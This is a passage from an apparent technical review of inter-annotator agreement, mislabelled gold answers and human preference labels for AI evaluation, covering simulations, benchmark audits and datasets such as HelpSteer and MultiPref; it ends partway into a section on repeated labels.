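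Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, used two simulated annotators to test whether disagreement caps accuracy. Each item was a number *x*, and each annotator answered "yes" with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), which is 50% when *x* is 0 and 88% when *x* is 2. Both annotators followed the same rule, so they disagreed only by chance. Each labelled half of the 1,000 training items, and both labelled the same 100 test items. Richie and colleagues trained a simple statistical model on the combined labels and repeated the process 100 times.

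On average, the annotators had a kappa of 0.16 with each other, while the model had a kappa of 0.35 with the annotators. Because "yes" and "no" were about equally common, these values correspond to raw agreement of 58% and about 67.5%. When annotators agree 58% of the time, the formula for two labels puts the ceiling between 58% and 70%. The model therefore agreed with the annotators much more often than they agreed with each other, but its agreement was still within that range.

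Richie and colleagues then made the task more realistic. They varied how random the annotators' answers were, gave the two annotators different thresholds for saying "yes", and let them use a second piece of information that the model did not have. In half of the settings, they also made the model answer partly at random, as the annotators did.

The model exceeded human agreement in 46 of the 54 combinations. Its lead grew when the annotators had different thresholds, because it learned a compromise closer to each annotator than they were to each other. It also exceeded human agreement in a setting that Richie and colleagues considered realistic, with slightly different thresholds, little missing information and an annotator kappa of 0.61.

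In all eight settings where the model fell short, it lacked information that the annotators had. In seven, it also answered partly at random. In the eighth, the annotators had the same threshold and answered with very little randomness, so they agreed mainly because both had information the model lacked. How often the model fell short depends on the settings Richie and colleagues chose, and the withheld information never had more than half the weight of the information the model could see. A model that lacked most of the information people use would fall short far more often.

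The belief that annotator agreement caps accuracy probably lasted because most older language systems scored below human agreement. They missed much of what a human reader notices, so they would have scored lower whether or not a ceiling existed. Scores also tend to be lower where people agree less, which can look like the effect of a limit. According to Richie and colleagues, the belief caused practical problems. In 2015, one team decided that existing tests of word similarity were no longer useful because systems had reached human agreement on them, and it paid for a new set of annotations. The older tests might still have separated better systems from worse ones.

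### Accuracy against an unseen truth

Researchers can sometimes set limits on how often people and systems are right without knowing the true labels. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) derives an upper limit on the average annotator's accuracy and a lower limit on the system's. If the system's lower limit is above the annotator's upper limit, the system is more accurate than the average annotator.

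The upper limit on annotators' average accuracy is the square root of their average agreement. It assumes that when one annotator is right about an item, another is at least as likely to be right as usual. Two annotators with accuracies *q*₁ and *q*₂ are then both right at least *q*₁ × *q*₂ of the time, and they agree whenever both are right. For 80% agreement, the limit is 89.4%, slightly below the 90% given by (1 + *X*)/2, which doesn't need this assumption. The square root is only approximate for a few annotators of unequal accuracy. If one of two annotators is always right and the other is right 80% of the time, they agree 80% of the time but their average accuracy is 90%, slightly above the limit. Xu and colleagues therefore also calculated a more cautious limit, which is higher when there are few annotators.

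The lower limit on a system's true accuracy is its score against the annotators' combined label. This requires another assumption, that when the combined label is wrong, the system is at least as likely to give the true label as to repeat the mistake. Any points it gains by matching wrong labels are then offset by points it loses for being right when the combined label is wrong.

To test both assumptions, Xu and colleagues showed ten online workers 100 pictures, each containing 20 to 40 coloured shapes, and asked them to name the most common colour or shape. A program had generated the pictures, so the right answers were known. The workers were right about the colour 83.6% of the time and the shape 54.2% of the time. Both assumptions held. For example, when the workers' combined answer about shape was wrong, the weaker of two image-recognition models still gave the right answer 57.9% of the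 time.

Xu and colleagues then applied the limits to three language tasks. The largest had a test set of 10,000 sentence pairs, and five annotators had judged whether one sentence in a pair followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither.

| Task | Average annotator, at most | Cautious limit | Best system, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation between two sentences | 87.9% | 90.4% | 91.9% |
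| Positive or negative sentiment | 93.9% | 96.0% | 97.1% |
| Sentiment in five classes | 66.0% | 79.0% | 59.1% |

The best system was above both limits on the first two tasks. Allowing for the size of the test sets, Xu and colleagues had more than 99.9% confidence in the first result but at most 62% in the second. On five-way sentiment, the limits do not show whether the system or the annotators were more accurate, because the system's true accuracy could be higher than 59.1% and the annotators' could be lower than 66.0%.

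These conclusions depend heavily on the assumption about mistakes. A language system trained on crowd workers' labels may have learned the workers' usual mistakes, and could then repeat a wrong label more often than it corrects one. The test with coloured shapes does not rule this out for language, and Xu and colleagues advise researchers to check by obtaining some true labels for their own task. Being more accurate than the average annotator is also a modest standard, because several annotators together can be more accurate than any one of them.

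### Wrong labels and comparisons between systems

Researchers often care less about a system's exact accuracy than about whether it is better than another system. Wrong gold labels make the difference harder to see. Suppose that a system answers a share *s* of two-way questions correctly, a share *e* of the gold labels is wrong, and the two kinds of mistake are independent. The system scores a point when it and the gold label are both right or both wrong:

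score = *s*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *s*)*e* = *e* + *s*(1 − 2*e*)

The first term, *e*, is the same for every system, so the measured gap between two systems is their true gap multiplied by 1 − 2*e*. The next table shows this for two systems with true accuracies of 95% and 85%.

| Wrong gold labels | Better system's score | Other system's score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.0% | 85.0% | 10 points |
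| 5% | 90.5% | 81.5% | 9 points |
| 10% | 86.0% | 78.0% | 8 points |
| 25% | 72.5% | 67.5% | 5 points |

The effect is most misleading when systems are nearly perfect. Raising accuracy from 98% to 99% halves the number of mistakes. If 10% of the gold labels are wrong, the measured score rises only from 88.4% to 89.2%, which looks like 7% fewer mistakes. Because the measured gap is smaller, detecting it takes about 1.6 times as many items when 10% of labels are wrong and four times as many when 25% are.

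With many possible labels, a wrong answer seldom matches a wrong gold label, so the gap shrinks only by a factor of about 1 − *e*. But if the mistakes are not independent, the gap can reverse. Suppose annotators mislabel 10% of items because of a shared habit. A system that is always right scores 90%, while one that copies the habit and is otherwise right scores 100%, although it is less accurate.

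### Mistakes that survive agreement

Teams often accept the labels on which two annotators agree and send only the others to an adjudicator. This works well if the annotators' mistakes are independent. In that case, two annotators who agree on 900 of 1,000 items with two possible labels are each right about 94.7% of the time, and both are wrong on only about three items.

Mistakes that cluster on hard items are a bigger problem. Under Beigman Klebanov and Beigman's easy-and-hard model, the same 900 agreements would come from about 800 easy items and half of 200 hard ones, where the annotators matched by chance. If each hard item has a right answer, about 50 of the agreed labels are wrong, and an adjudicator who looks only at disagreements will miss them.

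The number of lucky matches varies. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman's cautious estimate is 125, or 13.8% of the agreed labels. For that share to fall below 5%, the annotators could disagree on only 33 of the 1,000 items, which would mean a kappa of 0.93. Adding a third annotator and keeping only unanimous labels would instead leave about 850 items, with at most 7.7% from coin tosses.

These labels can make one system look better than another by chance. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman estimate that if two systems are equally good on the easy items and no better than guessing on the hard ones, the systems' scores on the 900 agreed items could still differ by up to 35 items, or 3.9 points. Their formula is very cautious, and a standard approximation gives about 16 items, or 1.8 points. Even the smaller figure is larger than many reported improvements.

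Larger test sets reduce the problem, because lucky matches increasingly cancel out. The usual test set for English taggers has about 130,000 words. But Beigman Klebanov and Beigman note that eight published taggers all scored between 97.10% and 97.33% on it, and doubt that all the reported improvements would be statistically significant.

They recommend testing systems only on agreed items and publishing an estimate of how many of those labels are unreliable. This makes comparisons fairer, but it leaves out many of the hardest items. The score then measures how well a system handles cases people find fairly clear, and the system may do much worse on the rest.

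### When the system is right and the reference is wrong

Recent physics tests show what can happen when systems become more reliable than the people who wrote the answers. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from theoretical physicists. A specialist in the right area could solve a typical problem in about a day or less. Each problem had a numerical answer that was hard to guess, and the physicist who contributed the problem usually supplied the solution.

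OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems. Chandra and colleagues initially marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they consulted the contributors, they found subtle errors in the original solutions. After the contributors corrected these errors, all of those answers proved right. The only problem Astra failed was to find an equation that would produce a given curve, which none of the other four AI agents solved either.

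The accuracy of the experts' first solutions therefore did not limit Astra's accuracy, although without the recheck it would have seemed to. The recheck started from answers that differed from the references, so it would have missed any mistake that Astra and a contributor shared. Two independent calculations are unlikely to produce the same wrong number, but some contributors had used AI tools on their problems, so their mistakes may not always have been independent of Astra's.

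A larger audit found the same problem in older tests. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, asked physicists to review questions from six widely used benchmarks. They classified 308 apparent errors by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol: 194 were due to a faulty question or reference answer, 95 to faulty grading, and only 19 to the model's own mistakes. These shares describe the cases the audit examined, not all the benchmark questions.

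On the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge, the model's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the auditors' corrections. The increase came from dropping 86 of the 202 questions, all of which the model had failed in an earlier run. The number it got right fell slightly, from about 96 to about 91. CMT-Benchmark, a test of condensed matter physics, is better evidence because the auditors kept 49 of its 50 questions, repairing 29. The model's score there rose from 61.0% to 87.2%.

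The corrections also changed how models compared. The next table shows GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on three of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Sol's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CritPt | 32.3% → 87.5% | 17.7% → 54.6% | 14.6 → 32.9 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 61.0% → 87.2% | 50.5% → 78.1% | 10.5 → 9.2 |
| PHYBench | 26.5% → 90.2% | 46.5% → 89.9% | −20.0 → 0.3 |

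If the faults had been independent of the models' answers, Sol's lead would have grown on every benchmark where it was ahead. The lead grew on CritPt, a set of research-level problems, but the first scores there came from another organisation's evaluation, which covered more questions. On CMT-Benchmark, the lead shrank slightly.

On PHYBench, most of the faults were in the grading. An automatic grader compared the form of an answer with the form of the reference, so it gave Sol no credit for writing the tension in a rope as P/(3√6) when the reference was the equivalent (√6/18)P. Faults like this one penalised Sol much more than Gemini, and the original scores put Sol 20 points behind Gemini even though the two were about equally accurate.

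## How often do people agree on which of two AI responses is better?

Researchers usually have no independent way to check which of two AI responses is better, so they rely heavily on how often people agree. Linguists have made the same kind of choice between syntax trees. Their results help show how much of the disagreement comes from choosing between two imperfect outputs and how much comes from a loosely defined standard such as helpfulness.

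### Choosing between two parses

In *Do dependency parsing metrics correlate with human judgments?*, Plank, Martínez Alonso and colleagues (2015) asked seven people experienced in dependency syntax which of two parsers had produced the better tree. Two to four of them judged the trees for each of five languages. They saw the trees as diagrams, without knowing which parser had produced each one and without access to the gold standard.

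The team used only test sentences for which the two parsers had produced different trees. It picked 200 at random for each language except Spanish, which had only 184. The sample therefore excluded sentences easy enough for both parsers to analyse identically.

| Language | Annotators | Raw agreement | Kappa | Agreement with the attachment score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Croatian | 2 | 80% | 0.59 | 75.5% |
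| Danish | 2–3 | 77% | 0.53 | 83.8% |
| English | 4 | 73% | 0.45 | 71.5% |
| German | 2 | 67% | 0.33 | 71.0% |
| Spanish | 4 | 60% | 0.20 | 66.3% |

The last column shows how often an annotator preferred the tree with the higher labelled attachment score. In Danish, German and Spanish, the score matched the annotators more often than the annotators matched each other, as a consistent system can.

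Often neither tree was right, because the parsers found the correct head and relation for only 78–79% of English words. At that rate, a tree for a typical 23-word sentence would contain about five errors. Annotators had to decide which errors were worse, but guidelines for drawing trees do not usually rank errors. The annotators tended to care more about heads than about relation labels. Plank and colleagues looked at 35 English sentences where most annotators had rejected the tree with the higher attachment score, and judged that attachment had decided the choice in 86% of them. The figure for 27 Spanish sentences was 67%.

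### The two figures from 2022

OpenAI and Anthropic each published an agreement rate for preference labels in 2022, but they compared different groups of people. Later papers often quote the two rates together. For example, *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses them to show that preference data contains many wrong or ambiguous labels.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that the labellers contracted to produce OpenAI's training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. OpenAI had chosen them with a screening test, partly for their ability to spot harmful responses. A separate group, hired without the test, agreed 77.3% of the time, so screening did not obviously raise agreement, although the two groups may have judged different responses. Labellers ranked four to nine responses at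 once, which gave 6 to 36 comparisons per prompt. These comparisons are not independent, because a labeller who dislikes one of nine responses marks it down in all eight comparisons that include it.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers agreed on about 63% of roughly 320 comparisons. This figure doesn't measure how often two workers agreed with each other. Anthropic had selected the workers for the quality of their writing and let them largely decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. The researchers suspected that the sample was unusually difficult, because their reward model was several percentage points less accurate on it than on the full test set. Sampling error alone could move the 63% figure by about five points in either direction.

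If annotators chose each position equally often, these rates correspond to a kappa of about 0.45 for OpenAI's training labellers and 0.26 for Anthropic's comparison. The linguists judging English parses also had a kappa of 0.45, so specialists judging sentence structure agreed no more often than contractors judging AI responses. The vagueness of "helpfulness" is therefore probably not the only reason for low agreement on preferences.

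### How the choice of pairs changes agreement

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI project, shows how strongly agreement depends on which responses people compare. Its researchers judged pairs of short summaries of Reddit posts.

| Pairs the researchers compared | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Two summaries from the same model, after reinforcement learning | about 65% |
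| One summary from a less trained model and one written by a person | about 80% |
| Pairs they had discussed with each other | about 95% |

The 95% suggests that the researchers could resolve most of their differences by talking, but it doesn't measure independent agreement. The first two rows differ by 15 points, although researchers from the same team did the same task. A dataset with equal numbers of both kinds of pair would show about 72.5% agreement, and one with only the easier kind would show 80%. Labellers on the project agreed 72% of the time in the training data, which mixed many kinds of pair.

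In one difficult pair, both summaries described a post by a woman who was anxious about shopping for a wedding dress. The first mentioned her problems with the bridal party but included a claim she had not quite made, that she had doubts about trying on dresses. The second was accurate but left out most of the post. Four workers chose the first summary and three chose the second.

Developers often collect pairs of similar quality because they compare responses from the particular model they want to improve. Most of OpenAI's comparisons in 2022 used responses from models it had trained on examples written by labellers. Wang, Zheng and colleagues used ten reward models to estimate the strength of each preference in Anthropic's data, and found many pairs with almost no difference in score. Anthropic had already discarded comparisons in which the worker reported only the weakest level of preference.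 If it had kept them, the researchers and crowd workers might have agreed even less often than 63% of the time.

### Filtering in the HelpSteer datasets

The agreement figures for HelpSteer3-Preference, released in 2025, look much higher. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements on the seven-option scale more heavily than small ones. The kappa was 0.896 for general prompts, 0.894 for science and mathematics, 0.897 for code and 0.857 for prompts in languages other than English. The science annotators had relevant degrees and the code annotators had worked as software engineers, but agreement in both groups was almost the same as for general prompts.

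However, the team calculated these values after removing much of the disagreement. It kept only the three closest labels for each pair and discarded the pair if those three were more than two points apart. The earlier HelpSteer2 data shows how much such filtering matters. *HelpSteer2* (2024) gives the figures for ratings, and Wang and colleagues give those for preferences in HelpSteer2-Preference.

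| HelpSteer2 labels | Weighted kappa at first | After the next step | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 0.465 | 0.706, after quality checks and removal of unreliable annotators | 0.791, after filtering |
| Preferences | 0.489 | 0.843, after filtering | 0.878, after removal of ties |

Some of this increase may come from removing careless labels, but the method would raise agreement even if nobody had been careless. If five people chose between two responses by tossing a coin, at least three would always choose the same one, so keeping the three most similar labels would produce 100% agreement by chance. The effect is weaker with more options and fewer annotators, but a kappa of 0.89 after filtering still does not measure how often two independent annotators agreed.

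The lower figure for other languages may not reflect more disagreement either. A different company's annotators labeled those prompts, and they gave more labels near the middle of the scale. This reduces the disagreement expected by chance, which lowers kappa. A rough calculation from the spread of the final labels gives an average squared difference of 0.8 to 0.9 for both general and multilingual prompts.

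### Agreement without filtering

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined the individual labels in two datasets, HelpSteer2 and MultiPref. They converted HelpSteer2's ratings into preferences. In MultiPref, four people compared the responses in each of about 10,000 pairs. Agreement, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.389 for HelpSteer2 and 0.268 for MultiPref.

They also counted the pairs on which annotators favoured different responses and at least one preference was stronger than slight. These pairs made up 24% of HelpSteer2 and 39% of MultiPref. In 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs and 11% of all MultiPref pairs, each response had at least one annotator who strongly preferred it.

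These percentages depend on the number of annotators. If each annotator independently had an 80% chance of favouring the same response, two annotators would disagree on 32% of response pairs, but there would be some disagreement among four annotators on 59%. The 39% for MultiPref is therefore not the rate at which two of its annotators would disagree.

### Experts, crowd workers and types of task

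*ResponseRank* (2025) reports that two of the four people who judged each MultiPref pair had a graduate degree in a relevant field and two were ordinary crowd workers. The kappa of 0.268 combines all four, so it does not show whether the experts agreed more closely.

An experiment in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) gives some indirect evidence that trained in-house annotators and members of the public judge responses differently. Both groups labelled the same 209 pairs and could choose a tie. The trained group gave the same label as an AI system on 64% of the pairs, and the public group on 44%. The two groups must therefore have disagreed with each other on at least 20% of the pairs, but this does not show which group was more consistent or more often right.

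Expertise does not guarantee high agreement. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts from a pool of 16 compared each of 5,651 pairs of AI-written research reports. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, for a kappa of 0.428, and all three agreed on 57.8% of the pairs. The topic made some difference:

| Topic | Kappa | Approximate raw agreement |
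|---|---|---|
| Law and regulation | 0.503 | 75% |
| Science and technology | 0.476 | 74% |
| Daily life | 0.371 | 69% |
| Arts | 0.348 | 67% |

The last column assumes that the experts chose each position equally often. Agreement was higher where they could check more of the content, but even on law they disagreed about a quarter of the time. The range was wider in *HREF* (2024), where 16 annotators with university degrees compared responses to 11 kinds of instruction. An annotator's agreement with the others ranged from 59.5% to 74.3%, depending on the kind.

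Agreement depends on the question asked as well as the topic. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowd workers agreed 61.7% of the time when they made one overall judgement. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety. With a single question, each worker has to decide how to weigh a helpful but risky answer against a safe but useless one. In *RMB* (2024), by contrast, student annotators agreed more often on harmlessness (86% of comparisons) than on helpfulness (70%).

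### Agreement on ratings

People often disagree about single responses too. In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024), pairs of Korean speakers rated responses from 1 to 5. They had half an hour of training, a scoring guide and an example of an answer that deserved a 5. They gave identical ratings 52.2% of the time and ratings one point apart 30.7% of the time, so about one in six responses received ratings at least two points apart.

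In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 crowd workers rated how well 900 AI responses supported human agency. Agreement between each worker and the average of the others was low, with an alpha of only 0.320. An average of several people's ratings varies less than one person's rating, so two individual workers would probably have agreed even less.

Annotators disagree partly because they use rating scales differently. In a study of aesthetic judgements, *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), the average rating ranged from 2.30 for the harshest annotator to 3.65 for the most generous. One annotator gave the lowest or highest score 10% of the time, and another 81%. Comparing two items removes this problem because the annotator judges both by the same standard. Annotators' rankings correlated with the group's ranking at 0.78 to 0.92 when they compared items and at 0.71 to 0.87 when they rated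 them.

Comparisons can also be biased, however. The annotators in that study chose the option labelled A between 53% and 70% of the time, and some never declared a tie, while one did so in about a quarter of cases. Comparing also had a much less clear advantage over rating in HelpSteer2, where weighted kappa was initially 0.489 for preferences and 0.465 for helpfulness ratings.

### Do people agree with themselves?

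Two people may disagree because of lasting differences in taste, or because one of them might have answered differently on another day. Researchers can look for the second cause by showing the same person the same pair again to measure self-agreement.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested on a small scale how consistently people choose between personalised AI responses. Participants supplied facts about themselves and questions they had asked ChatGPT. They then compared two responses from the same model, only one of which drew on the personal facts. Ten participants returned after three days and repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same response as before 68.0% of the time.

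| First answer | Same response preferred again | Rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | 41–74% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | 60–84% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% | 57–77% |

As the ranges show, these rates would be imprecise even if all 75 comparisons were independent. The comparisons were not independent, because each person contributed seven or eight on average, so one erratic participant could shift the result noticeably. The 15-point gap between strong and slight preferences could easily be due to chance. Measuring a rate near 68% to within three points would take about 930 independent comparisons.

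The team nevertheless judged slight preferences too inconsistent and tested its reward model only on the "much better" labels. This choice may be sensible, but 29 repeated comparisons are weak evidence for it.

An AI model had selected pairs with large differences between the responses, which should raise the 68% by making repeated choices more consistent. But the scale's "about the same" option lowers the figure, because someone who moved from "slightly better" to a tie counted as inconsistent even though they hadn't reversed their preference.

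Each participant judged responses to their own questions, so no two participants judged the same pair, and the study cannot show whether people agree with themselves more often than with each other. Participants agreed with themselves 68% of the time, which is close to many of the figures for agreement between different people, but those people judged other pairs under other rules.

### Why treebank figures look higher

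The MIT students who annotated Wall Street Journal text agreed on the head and relation of 90.33% of words, while OpenAI's training labellers agreed on 72.6% of comparisons. The 18-point difference does not show that sentence structure is that much clearer than helpfulness.

An attachment score counts every word, including "the" in "the flight", whose head is almost never in doubt. If 85 words in 100 were so easy that annotators always agreed on them, and they agreed on 73% of the other 15, their overall agreement would be 96%. A preference dataset made mostly of close pairs has few easy items to raise its overall agreement in this way.

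Agreement rates also depend on the unit being compared. A preference is one judgement about two whole responses, while a 24-word sentence adds 24 judgements to a treebank score. If agreement had been scored by whole sentences, the students would probably have looked much less consistent than OpenAI's labellers, with identical trees for only about 9% of 24-word sentences, or more if their disagreements clustered in the same sentences.

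Two annotators choosing at random between two responses would agree half the time, so the 72.6% agreement on preferences is only 22.6 points above chance. Chance accounts for very little of the 90.33% agreement on treebanks.

Some treebank tasks are closer to preference labeling because they offer two options and leave out many easy cases. The Prague annotators agreed on 75.1% of their plural nouns, and the linguists choosing between English parses agreed on 73%. These figures are a fairer comparison for preference labels than an attachment score, and are much closer to the agreement OpenAI found.

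### Better responses and the limits of expertise

As AI systems improve, the differences between good responses may become harder to see. The Korean ratings fit this explanation, since annotators agreed most often about the worst responses and less and less often towards the top of the scale. But the annotators may have been able to tell good responses apart, and had a clear idea of failure but different standards for a perfect score.

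Anthropic found a similar pattern in its reward models, which predicted workers' choices less accurately when both responses had high scores. The company gave three possible reasons: good responses may be harder to tell apart, the training data contained few of them, and two high-scoring responses usually have similar scores. If the two responses differed in quality as much as a typical weaker pair, only the first reason would clearly apply. The test also measured a model's accuracy rather than agreement between people.

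The Reddit summaries do not settle whether good responses are harder to compare. Researchers agreed least about pairs from a model with more training, but both summaries in those pairs came from the same model, so they may have been hard to compare because they were similar rather than because they were good. None of these studies tested this directly by giving the same people weak and strong pairs with equally large differences in quality.

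Raters may also lack the knowledge to judge a response, but specialists disagree too. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists assessed comments on research papers, some written by human reviewers and some by AI. Even when they agreed that a criticism was right, they often disagreed about how much it mattered. Two scientists agreed on whether a comment was correct 85.8% of the time, but on its significance, rated on three levels, only 59.9% of the time. The figures for AI comments alone were similar, at 87.6% and 59.3%.

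People who cannot check a response may still agree about it. Anthropic did not expect its crowd workers to do much fact-checking, and found that they often preferred responses containing web links that did not work. Two workers who don't open the links can choose the same response, and they may agree less often if one of them starts checking.

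## When preference labels conflict, is someone wrong?

A crowd worker who prefers a response because of its web links has made a mistake if the links do not work, but it is harder to identify a mistake in preferring a 53-word answer to a 356-word one.

Researchers explain conflicting labels in three ways. Some assume that every comparison has one true preference, so at least one of the labels is an error. Others think people differ in their values, needs or reading of the prompt, so several labels can be valid. More recently, others have argued that some labels reflect no settled preference, in which case neither annotator is right or wrong.

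### One true preference

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, openly assume that each comparison between two responses has a true preference label that nobody observes, and they estimate how reliably each annotator reports it. They object that developers often treat a 3–2 vote like a 5–0 vote.

This assumption is reasonable, since annotators differ in care and knowledge, and some responses really are worse. *Tracing How Annotators Think*, a 2025 study of how people read while comparing responses, found that re-reading was more common among annotators who agreed, so some conflicts may come from hasty work. But annotators who disagreed more often went back and forth between the two responses, which suggests they were more likely undecided or comparing responses of similar quality than careless.

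A method like this has no answer key, so it rates annotators largely by how well their labels fit everyone else's. Someone who always prefers short answers will therefore look unreliable in a group that likes long ones. Huang and colleagues write that the true preference is "not intended to force a single objectively correct answer", but they still score annotators by how often their labels match it.

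Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, showed the effect with simulated data. They created 150 annotators, split them about 80/20 into two groups, and gave the groups opposite opinions on some of 500 questions with two possible answers. Annotators sometimes answered at random. As the groups disagreed on more questions, five methods that assume each question has one correct answer got worse at recovering the minority's opinions but stayed accurate on the majority's.

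NUTMEG, which infers a separate true answer for each group, recovered both sets of opinions, although it was less accurate for the minority. Its estimates of each annotator's reliability correlated at 0.81 with the real values, compared with 0.58 for a similar method that assumes a single true answer. The simulation suits NUTMEG because everyone in a group shares the same opinions and the method is given each annotator's group, whereas real annotators who like short answers may have nothing else in common.

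### Several valid preferences

To find out why people prefer different responses, Zhang and colleagues read 100 pairs with conflicting preferences from each of MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They sorted the likely causes into ten categories, and three of the researchers then classified 50 new pairs from each dataset. The table shows six of these categories. A pair can have more than one cause, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

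| Likely cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Advice on choosing a gold or silver necklace, in 356 or 53 words | 38% | 44% |
| Format | A numbered list or headings, for a comparison of two styles of hot pot | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear prompt | "Pretend you are a postgresql server", answered with a self-description or with a command line | 20% | 22% |
| Taste | Two bean recipes in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
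| Technical level | Two explanations of Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
| Errors | False statements or broken output | 14% | 24% |

The other four categories concern refusals, such as whether a response should refuse and how it should word the refusal. These conflicts were much more common in MultiPref. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual tastes and relatively few from annotators' errors.

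The table supports that conclusion only in part. Zhang and colleagues inferred the causes from the responses instead of asking the annotators for their reasons. If one response is longer and also contains an error, an annotator may have rejected it for either reason. The three classifiers agreed only moderately about the causes, with a kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. Nobody labelled a pair twice, so someone who chose the 53-word answer might have chosen the longer one a week later. Errors were also a likely cause in about a quarter of the HelpSteer2 conflicts.

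People may also choose different responses because they find both acceptable. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hidden Consensus* with 20 Malaysian participants and 107 prompts on topics drawn from Malaysian online discussions, such as religion, language and work. Three participants judged three AI responses to each prompt. They marked each response as acceptable or not and gave a short reason, but did not have to pick a winner.

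In 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two of the three responses were acceptable to a majority. Participants accepted more than one response 70% of the time. Chua and colleagues argue that a procedure that keeps only the most popular response discards others with majority support. It can also exaggerate the winner's lead. The response in position A was the single winner for 57 prompts and the response in position C for 14, but A had majority support in 79 prompts and C in 73.

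Two answers to the same question can both be defensible. For example, Malaysia's independence can be dated to 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore joined it to form Malaysia.

However, the 79% is weaker evidence than it looks. Participants chose "acceptable" in 625 of 963 ratings (65%). If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of the prompts would have had two or more responses with majority support. The figure therefore shows that participants accepted many responses, but not that they agreed on which ones to accept. Their written reasons are better evidence. On a prompt about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, all three participants accepted a response with pragmatic advice, and two also accepted one that weighed moral principle against career obligations, because it offered realistic options.

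Someone can also find two responses acceptable and still think one is clearly better. *Hidden Consensus* did not measure such preferences, and its result is a poor guide to ordinary prompts because the sample was small and the topics were deliberately contentious. It does show that a forced choice can produce conflicting labels from two people who would both have been content with either response.

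### No settled preference

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that researchers should check whether a label reflects a preference before deciding how to combine it with others. They sort annotators' responses by how much each one reveals about what the annotator values.

| Kind of response | Signal | Typical sign | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the person has no opinion but answers anyway | None | Different answers to the same question, about content that gives little reason to prefer anything | Exclude it or give it less weight |
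| Constructed preference: the person forms a view on the spot | Weak | The answer changes with wording or context | Improve the question and interpret the answer with caution |
| Measurement artefact: the task has gone wrong | None | Signs of confusion or careless reading | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | Strong, though some are not fully formed | The answer is stable over time and across wordings | Train on it and preserve differences between people |

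The idea of non-attitudes comes from survey research. In 1964, Philip Converse reported that when people were asked the same political questions at different times, their answers were only weakly correlated on several issues. Many respondents apparently had no stable opinion and answered to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Later researchers found that adding an "I don't know" option could change the results greatly.

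The idea of constructed preferences comes from research on decisions. Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often build a preference from whatever considerations seem relevant when they are asked. Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic had shown in 1971 that people may choose option A over option B but rate B higher. People also choose differently when they read about a "90% survival rate" than a "10% mortality rate".

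Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar behaviour in PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for AI responses. They found 683 cases in which one person had scored two very similar exchanges. In 136 of these (20%), the scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. In 44 of those 136, the two exchanges were identical. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100.

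They classified 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine preference that was not yet fully formed. The team had selected the 44 for being inconsistent, so the 57% share of non-attitudes does not apply to preference labels in general. The classification also depended on content. They counted conflicting scores for a greeting as non-attitudes because a greeting gives people little to have a preference about, but someone could have scored it low for being dull and high for being polite.

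In a second dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. When the same person rated two prompts with the same meaning, the two ratings were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

Inconsistent annotators also tended to see less harm. The more consistent half gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average, and removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a sign that inconsistency does more than add random noise. The scale may explain part of the pattern, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

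They accept that many comparisons between a clearly good and a clearly bad response probably reflect stable preferences, and that someone who chooses response A in 75% of contexts has a weak but real preference for it. Their argument is strongest for unfamiliar or value-laden questions, and both of their datasets contain scores for single items, so it is uncertain how common non-attitudes are when people compare two responses.

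### What repeated labels can show

Suppose annotators split evenly between two responses. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that one forced choice per person cannot show why, however many people take part. The table lists three situations that would produce the same split.

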